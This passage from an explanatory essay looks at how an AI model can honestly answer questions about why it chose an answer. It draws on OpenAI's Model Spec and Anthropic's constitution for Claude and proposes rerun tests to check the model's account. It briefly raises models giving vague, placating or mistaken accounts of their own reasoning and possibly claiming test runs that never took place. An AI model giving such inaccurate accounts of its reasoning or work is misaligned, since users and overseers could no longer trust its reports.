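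The question "Why did you choose A?" resembles both the takeover and the hash examples. It has several plausible answers, as the takeover did, and hearing them may help, but a procedure gives a better answer than the model's guess, as with the hash. The examples therefore favour giving a guess, labelled as one, and then testing it. OpenAI's expectation that the same proof gets the same mark whether the student's name is Mike or Maria is practically a rerun test already, since it can be checked by changing the name and running the prompt again.

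OpenAI announced a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty in the new version includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, so the older examples are probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's approach.

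In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says that the model should not lie about itself or its reasoning, and should not convey more or less confidence than it has. The honesty section has no specific rule for a user who asks why Claude gave an answer, but several of its general rules apply. An unqualified "because A has more experience" would break the rule on confidence unless Claude had good grounds for it. Deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy or placate someone also count as dishonest, so "I weighed everything holistically" could break the rules too. Claude may decline to share information about itself. It may also brainstorm ideas it doesn't hold, so it could list possible causes on request.

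Anthropic also wants Claude's visible reasoning to reflect the reasoning that drives its behaviour. A rule against lying isn't enough to achieve that, because a model can be wrong about the cause of its answer without lying. Models also don't always follow their developers' rules. OpenAI tested compliance with its whole Model Spec and found rates from 72 percent for GPT-4o to 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking. The newer GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87 percent.

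A chatbot that could start new chats with copies of itself could do the testing itself. It could rerun the hiring question 20 times with each change and reply, "I picked A 16 times out of 20 with your remark and 7 times without it." The employer should still check the software's log to confirm that those runs took place.
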